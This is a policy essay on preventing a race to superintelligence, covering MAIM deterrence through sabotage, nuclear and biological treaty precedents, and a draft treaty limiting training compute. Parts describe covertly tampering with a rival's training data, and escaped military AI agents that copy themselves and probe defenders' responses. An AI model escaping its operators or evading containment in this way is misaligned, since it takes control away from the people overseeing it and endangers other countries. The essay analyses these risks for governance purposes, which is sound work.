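Intelligence agencies first spy on a rival to find out where it trains its models, who works on them and how far the work has got. Covert sabotage comes next. A blackmailed insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could interfere with training so subtly that the finished model simply performs worse than expected. If that isn't enough, the saboteurs can attack openly, for example by disabling a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. Strikes on the data centre itself come later, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they will probably be unnecessary. A further step is to threaten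 things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja thought in September 2025 that capable states could already do all this. Leading projects needed hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies had lax security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM is stable only if projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss the order of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. States should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Eventually, inspections would replace some of the spying.

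MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the aim is to stop the project. But in the early steps, if hackers ruin a training run and the engineers blame their own code, the project loses some time and nobody receives a warning.

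### Three levers for nonproliferation

The first lever is compute security. Governments would track advanced AI chips somewhat as they track uranium, by licensing exports and using chips that can report their location. The second is information security, which protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from hackers and dishonest employees. The third is AI security. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers are, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. AI security also includes technical work on keeping AI under its operators' control.

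A services-based defence could use all three levers, and AI services could do much of the routine work, such as searching shipping records for smuggled chips. The levers would do much less to a holdout state, which trains its own models and can remove any safeguard it dislikes. They also depend on that state's help, because terrorists could get chips and models in China if China did not protect them.

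That help may be available. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that the United States and China may share an interest in controlling AI that could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. He warns that this would be harder than controlling nuclear material, because the same knowledge has enormous peaceful uses and prohibited work is hard to spot.

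Nonproliferation and MAIM conflict over how well to protect model weights, because better protection keeps out both terrorists and the foreign spies on whom MAIM relies. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), notes that people who favour MAIM might not want AI companies to reach the highest security level, which is meant to stop even the best state hackers. An intermediate level might stop a criminal gang but not a major intelligence agency, though that balance would be hard to keep as AI made the gangs better at hacking.

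### How strong the threat must be

The earlier condition for deterrence, *pC* > *G*, assumed that an actor keeps its gain even if somebody punishes it. Sabotage is different because a state whose project fails gains nothing. Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state if it succeeds, and that rivals stop it with probability *p*, which costs the state a loss *L*. The expected gain is 100(1 − *p*) and the expected loss is *pL*. The threat deters the state when

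*pL* > 100(1 − *p*), or *p* > 100/(100 + *L*).

If the state would lose only a data centre worth 20, its rivals must be able to stop its bid for superintelligence more than 83 per cent of the time to deter it. If it would lose 1,000, perhaps because the threat includes a wider war, just over 9 per cent is enough. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to a government.

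The prize could be much larger than 100. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.) One condition is that the threat must outweigh the possible gain. Abecassis points out that a government may think it must either dominate its rivals or submit to them. Success would then be worth far more, because it would also remove the danger of a rival succeeding first.

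| Loss if rivals stop the bid | Chance of stopping it needed if success is worth 100 | Chance needed if success is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 98% |
| 200 | 33% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

Even the first row may be too favourable to MAIM. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at RAND, objected in 2025 that a state which gives in to the threat loses its AI project anyway. If so, trying and failing leaves it almost no worse off than giving in, and its rivals would need to be nearly certain of stopping the bid in order to deter it.

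Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a model from a copy saved before the sabotage, and operators can switch off machines before an attack spreads to all of them. In the strategy games Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down.

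A threat that is slightly too weak to deter a state may only postpone the outcome its rivals fear, because the state can try again after each failure. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, it loses 20 with each failure, and rivals stop 80 per cent of its attempts. On average it will fail four times before it succeeds, losing 80 to gain 100. It therefore has a reason to continue, and if the odds stay the same it will probably succeed in the end.

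Threats of larger losses are harder to believe. The probability *p* depends on whether the rivals notice the bid, whether they dare to act and whether the attack works. If they would notice it four times in five and then risk a war one time in ten, *p* is at most 8 per cent, just too low for even a threatened loss of 1,000 to deter the bid. Threatening only the data centre is more believable but may not deter. Threatening a war may deter only if the government making the threat seems willing to suffer in that war too.

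### Knowing when to act

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are doubtful. Perhaps the most important missing feature is an obvious trigger. A government knows how to respond to an incoming missile, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

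AI may already be starting to speed up its own development without anyone having planned it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) suggests that the importance of coding agents may mark an early stage of this process. No state has treated their importance as a reason to attack a data centre.

AI companies can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, as Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay, and engineers can improve a model considerably after its initial training. Foreign spies will usually know less than the companies. Abecassis also finds the original plan circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier,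 at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can see those more easily, though such limits would also delay many useful kinds of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through talks and, if necessary, small attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

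Attacks on power grids seem a poor comparison. Hackers who try to black out a country know that they are attacking it, whereas a government whose companies automate a little more research each month may believe that it has done nothing threatening. A deliberately vague threat can discourage a state from approaching a line only if the state knows roughly which actions bring it closer.

A state could also hide its project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest it might build data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think MAIM can only be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja may not disagree, since they want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

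### The risk of war

States might be afraid to carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to decide whether an American superintelligence was worse than the risk of nuclear war, and they might well decide that it was not.

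Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could also prevent the attack, so the rivals would feel pressure to strike early, on uncertain evidence. Mazarr and the others warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in the earlier RAND essay.

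Better computer security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own weaknesses. If this defeated hackers and saboteurs, rival states could threaten the projects only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

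Rendall and colleagues list three risks of an AI race: losing it, preventive war, and humans losing control of AI altogether. They give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself. They are more worried because China claims Taiwan, whose factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips.

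In discussing preventive attacks in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller takes the view that political leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what AI can do. A state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI in exchange for damaging the leading state's, so threatening to respond in kind may not deter it. A state that is ahead might also attack, to keep its lead. But China might prefer not to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

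Mueller says a government can avert such attacks by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Protection conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining easy to damage. Mazarr makes protection central to an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and defending their data centres and preparing their societies for AI-driven disasters. Mazarr thinks this could work because superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will give one state complete dominance. If it arrived suddenly, the promises would be much harder to keep.

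Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of racing to superintelligence. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival whether or not anyone recommends it, and that agreed steps and inspections should make the temptation less dangerous. If a state races anyway, it will have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and everyone else will take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a good answer to critics who offer no alternative to MAIM, but a weaker one to Mazarr, whose alternative also includes transparency and intelligence-gathering, without the threat of sabotage.

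Leaders would risk a war to stop superintelligence only if they believed it would give its owner a decisive advantage. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a first strike on a major nuclear power safe, because nobody could test the attack properly and the defenders could use decoys or disconnect their systems from outside networks. A government that shared this doubt would have less reason to sabotage rivals or to race. Persuading governments that superintelligence means domination makes threats of sabotage more credible, but it may also start the race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing yet, and fear that American talk of a race could change that. They recommend sharing AI safety research with rivals, since no state gains if another loses control of its AI.

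In December 2025 Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States was in the lead. Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, Delaney gave a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent, which is far too low for the world to rely on, although military planners could not ignore it. These estimates are one person's guesses, but Delaney takes both sides of the argument seriously.

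### What a services-only coalition could threaten

Suppose a coalition of states gave up autonomous agents but kept its AI services, and a holdout state then began an intelligence recursion. The coalition would still have most of the means that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for stopping it. It could cut off chips and trade, bribe engineers, hack data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles, none of which requires an agent with open-ended goals.

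The coalition would also risk retaliation against its own data centres, which would be running the surveillance and protection that keep rogue agents in check. An exchange of attacks that only slowed the holdout's project might leave the whole coalition open to an escaped AI. MAIM requires states to leave their data centres vulnerable, which the coalition could hardly do while relying on them for protection. It might protect the data centres that run services and leave the ones that train new models exposed, but a rival would need inspectors to tell which was which.

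Bounded services should be good enough for detection. They could compare satellite images, track electricity use and chip purchases, and sort through intercepted messages. Getting access to the information is the difficult part, and an autonomous agent would face most of the same obstacles. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion takes months, people would also have time to study the evidence and decide what to do.

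If it took only days, the coalition would be tempted to let a machine start the attack. Mueller mentions an automatic response as the extreme way to make a threat believable, and compares it to Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine. A program that attacked whenever its sensors reported a certain pattern might count as a bounded service, but it would still be very dangerous because a false alarm could start a war with a nuclear power.

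AI services would be enough for the mildest and most violent forms of sabotage, spying and air strikes. Spies can recruit insiders and militaries can fire missiles at a chosen target without an AI agent. Some cyberattacks can also be bounded, as Stuxnet was when its makers programmed it in advance to damage one kind of equipment. Services would be harder to use in a long fight inside a network whose AI defenders repair flaws within minutes. People could approve the target and the limits beforehand and let the software work within them, as they do with some drones, but Vermeer's doubts about tightly controlled "hunter" AIs also apply here. If the service were too slow, the coalition would have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. By giving up agents, the coalition might therefore lose some of its options between spying and air strikes.

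In return, the coalition could offer the holdout state reassurance that nobody else was attempting a recursion, which a racing state could not. If the holdout state believed this, it would have less to fear from holding back, and success would be worth less to it. In the table, when the threatened loss is 1,000, reducing the prize from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of stopping the bid that is needed for deterrence from 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

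The holdout state might not believe it, however. Drexler's services would speed up AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI assists people, but a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to see how much of the research people were still doing. A coalition that followed Drexler's model faithfully could look, from outside, like a project that rivals should sabotage under MAIM.

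## The nuclear and biological weapons treaties as precedents

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) contains the best-known exemption for great powers. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The Biological Weapons Convention exempts nobody, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Both treaties came after a failed attempt to put every country, including the strongest, under a single authority.

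### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal considered how the world might control them. Its advisers, guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous atomic work. Inspectors enforcing an ordinary ban would have to work out whether a country's nuclear plant was meant for electricity or for bombs. If the authority had a monopoly, any such plant outside its control would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

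The financier Bernard Baruch added penalties for violators to the American proposal and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He estimated that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months. He thought this left too little time for a long debate, so no great power should be able to veto a violator's punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system of control was working.

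Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and controls afterwards, and insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

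Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement, since Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Later evidence suggests the two sides were much further apart. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans would not give up the bomb without firm controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

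Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any of several causes might have been enough to produce the failure. Removing the veto would not have solved the problem of enforcement. The commission's report mentioned that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, so punishing the Soviet Union could have meant war.

### What the exemption bought

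By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than experts had expected, which made it unrealistic for one authority to own all the mines, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain, in which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The proposal led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

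The NPT, which took effect in 1970, made this a worldwide arrangement. Its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons exempts the states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, now Russia, Britain, France and China), and these states went on deterring one another with their arsenals. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must admit IAEA inspectors, who compare a plant's records with their own measurements. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a shortfall should worry them.

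In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

The treaty is probably only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that about 40 countries are able to build them, and they think the offer of civilian technology persuaded some not to. American promises of protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to arm. Some studies have found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the treaty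 made a weapons programme less likely.

The exemption also gave the two superpowers a reason to enforce the treaty, because the treaty restricted other countries without limiting the superpowers' arsenals. Baruch's plan would have restricted the superpowers too, and they could not agree on it. An exemption for American and Chinese military AI agents might similarly persuade the two countries best able to police everyone else to join.

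Inspections have been less reliable against determined cheats. Iraq was able to hide a weapons programme from the IAEA until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War because inspectors mostly visited places that Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider powers, but only in countries that accept them.

A member can also leave the treaty legally with three months' notice. In September 2026 some Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to do so, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice in less than a year, and their targets included nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. In November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

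Another Iranian lawmaker, quoted in an Egyptian news report, فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), thought this was the wrong order. He said that senior officials had decided against leaving, and that Iran should withdraw only if it already had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could be damaging. A state that followed this advice would secretly be a holdout for years before it withdrew.

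Other governments may conclude from the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that forgoing nuclear weapons leaves a country open to attack. Iran stayed in the treaty and its enemies bombed it, while North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered a similar attack. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. Even so, a government asked to give up military AI agents will consider what happened to these countries.

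### The disarmament promise

In return for their exemption, the five nuclear powers promised in Article VI of the NPT to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they set no deadline. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. American and Russian cuts then reduced the total to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

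That is a large reduction, but it has stopped for the warheads that matter most, those in military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year, to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

In May 2026 the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even while they quarrelled about one another's arsenals.

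Negotiators also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). This suggests that even an easy commitment can be dropped during a larger dispute. It need not mean that China or the United States had changed its position, since both countries' presidents had endorsed the principle in 2024.

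The record is discouraging for proposals to exempt military agents temporarily. The United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals when it suited them, China is rapidly expanding its own, and the other treaty members have no way to make any of them disarm. A treaty on AI could set an expiry date for the exemption, but someone would still have to enforce it against the exempt states.

### A separate rule for rogue actors

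In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which deals with terrorists and smugglers and doesn't require any state to disarm. It requires every country to deny terrorists and smugglers help in obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such activity a crime, and secure dangerous materials.

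Because the Security Council can bind all UN members, the resolution also covers countries that never joined the NPT. Pakistan, one of those countries, had a temporary seat on the council at the time and voted in favour. A state can refuse limits on its own weapons and still want to keep such weapons away from terrorists. A similar agreement on rogue AI agents is therefore plausible even if the great powers keep their military agents.

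The resolution has weak enforcement, however. Each government polices its own territory and reports to a UN committee, which reviews the reports but cannot punish a government for doing too little. This arrangement would work poorly against an escaped AI agent with copies in twenty countries, because the agent could recover in any country that failed to act.

The resolution's definition of a non-state actor would also need changing. It covers a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A military AI agent that escapes was acting under lawful authority until it stopped obeying, and its government may not admit the loss of control. A version of the resolution for AI could require governments to report lost agents promptly and let other countries shut down any copies on their own computers.

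### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials saw little military need for such weapons when they had nuclear ones. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A country that has joined and suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself.

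The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian biotechnology but developed weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Alibek said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

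In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, giving foreigners an early clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove it. Strong evidence came only in 1994, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

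The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied that it was for weapons. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government still accuses it of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

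The lack of inspections also hurt countries that kept their promise. Alibek said he and his colleagues believed the United States was cheating too. American officials could deny it, but they had no agreed way to prove they were complying. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of the reasons for having it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the proposed system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies and militaries would probably raise the same objection to inspections. In September 2025 President Trump said that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention. AI services could search shipping records and scientific papers for signs of cheating, but they would not give inspectors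 the right to enter a laboratory.

The ban did limit the Soviet Union, which could not openly use biological weapons as a deterrent while denying that it had them. Secrecy would limit a state with military AI agents less, because an agent can steal information or plan a campaign without anyone knowing that it exists.

### Counting agents

| | What inspectors can count | How a cheat could get around them |
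|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Build a secret reactor or enrichment plant, which takes years |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories and large fermenters | Keep a small sample and grow more when needed |
| Autonomous agents | Advanced chips and large data centres | Copy the software and run it on computers meant for services |

AI agents are more like germs than plutonium. A country that destroys a kilogram of plutonium in front of inspectors has one kilogram less, but a country that deletes an agent in front of them may have another copy. Baruch's monopoly would not solve this, because an agent can run on the same machines as a translation service, so inspectors could not recognise it by its equipment as they could a forbidden nuclear plant.

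The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants a regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and China would keep the most powerful AI models and jointly stop them from spreading. The writer Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks treaties banning lethal AI drones or limiting AI development would be unwise, partly because states could easily hide or falsify software and training data.

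Charles Ferguson's objection is stronger against a treaty under which the United States and China would have to prove to each other that they had no forbidden agents than against an arrangement that lets both keep such agents and denies other countries the chips to train their own. The second proposal faces a different difficulty, because a country that steals or downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips than one that trains its own, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium.

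The list of exempt states might also go out of date quickly. Niall Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including makers of open-source models, would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date has lasted largely because nuclear material is hard to make. A similar cut-off for AI would have to be based on something that stays scarce, such as the most advanced chips, or governments would need to revise it every year.

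Niall Ferguson argues that China should want limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, although the Soviet Union was unwilling to negotiate until it had caught up. The Soviet case seems to weigh against his argument. In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable to a country that had just used two atomic bombs, yet it chose to build its own bomb.

Exempt states might also find it harder to stop racing with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which improving AI stops being useful. An American or Chinese general could therefore always argue for a better AI agent.

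### If an exempt agent escapes

The NPT's exemption for nuclear-weapon states is tolerable partly because a warhead, though it can be stolen, cannot copy itself or try to escape. An AI agent under a similar exemption could do both, so it would put other countries at risk even if the state that built it never meant to attack them.

Soviet biological weapons are a closer precedent. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the deaths from the Sverdlovsk leak. Smallpox does, and in 1971 ten people caught it in the town of Aralsk and three died. A former Soviet official later blamed the outbreak on a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Health workers contained it with quarantine and mass vaccination. Defenders might also contain an escaped AI agent, but unlike a virus, it could look for weaknesses in their response.

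The number of exempt states therefore matters even if all of them are careful. If each of *N* exempt programmes has a probability *r* of losing an agent in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*NT*).

If each exempt programme has a 1 per cent risk of an escape each year, two programmes have a 33 per cent chance of at least one escape over 20 years, five have a 63 per cent chance, and nine have an 84 per cent chance. The real risk is unknown, and not every escape would be a disaster. But an exemption for military agents should come with requirements that the NPT does not impose on its nuclear powers, such as inspections of containment and a duty to warn other countries at once.

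### Technology in return for restraint

A state might accept an inferior position in exchange for something valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the core of the NPT by the end of 1966, but other countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers then added a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to see whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race.

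Two countries, a leader and a laggard, each have a stock of AI knowledge. A discovery that only the leader has is worth *α* to it in each period, and a discovery that both have is worth *α*/2 to each. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both countries. After enough discoveries, one country reaches "transformative AI". From then on, the winner gains *τ* in every period and the other country loses *κ*.

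Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, the race begins. Each shared discovery lowers the leader's payoff by *α*/2 per period, but the leader no longer has to worry about losing the race or about the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without doing research, but gives up its chance of coming first.

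Stafford and Trager find that countries sometimes keep the bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, both keep it if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather stop sharing. Lower stakes can also make agreement impossible. When Stafford and Trager reduce *κ* from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to offer it.

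Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing technology with it would work. While the payments continue, the leader gets further ahead, until the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to stay credible. In some cases the bargain holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because that research would be expensive and could cause an accident that exposes it.

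The bargain compensates the laggard for the leader's exemption but still leaves the leader free to build transformative AI. It would suit a moderately ambitious rival better than a government that expects the winner to dominate it forever. The model also assumes that the shared knowledge can't itself cause an accident, but some countries used civilian nuclear help to build weapons.

A coalition that relied on AI services could offer them as the equivalent of civilian nuclear power, most obviously by letting the other state use its models over the internet while keeping the software at home. Stafford and Trager mention such access as an alternative to sharing knowledge, but it has the same weakness as payment, because the coalition could cut it off once the other state had fallen far behind. The American order that suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how suddenly access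 can end. Handing over the models themselves would be a more credible promise, but the other state could then turn them into agents.

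## A draft treaty to ban superintelligence and its clauses on states that refuse

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would forbid every country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Unlike the NPT, it exempts no state from its limits, and it would let members use force against a country that never signed. The researchers want the ban to last until superintelligence would be safe to build, which they think could take decades.

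Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their premise, which MIRI repeats in its *Summary* (2026), is that anyone who builds one with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. The draft will look excessive to anyone who rejects that premise. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments don't yet want such an agreement.

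The United States and China would have to lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let other countries continue, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and their inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run in any member country. They would face the same limits as everyone else but have far more say over how those limits worked.

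### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need permission and could use only approved techniques. Training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. This is a low limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many. People could keep using more powerful models that already existed, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

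Governments would enforce these limits by controlling the chips. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under inspection. On fairly optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ training operations a second, so a run of *C* operations on *N* chips takes *C*/(10¹⁵*N*) seconds.

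| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

Limits on computing power would become less effective over time without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, work that once took 16 chips two years would take them nine days. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips.

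Governments would enforce the research ban partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and Scher and colleagues think a few hundred of them are critical. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, which foreign intelligence agencies could easily miss.

### AI services under the ban

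The draft treaty would still let people run existing models and develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. Its technical body could permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations for such a purpose. A coalition could therefore use AI services to patch software, search shipping records and watch for rogue agents. But it could not build the defence Drexler described in 2019, which relies on superintelligent services, because the draft limits general ability in both services and agents.

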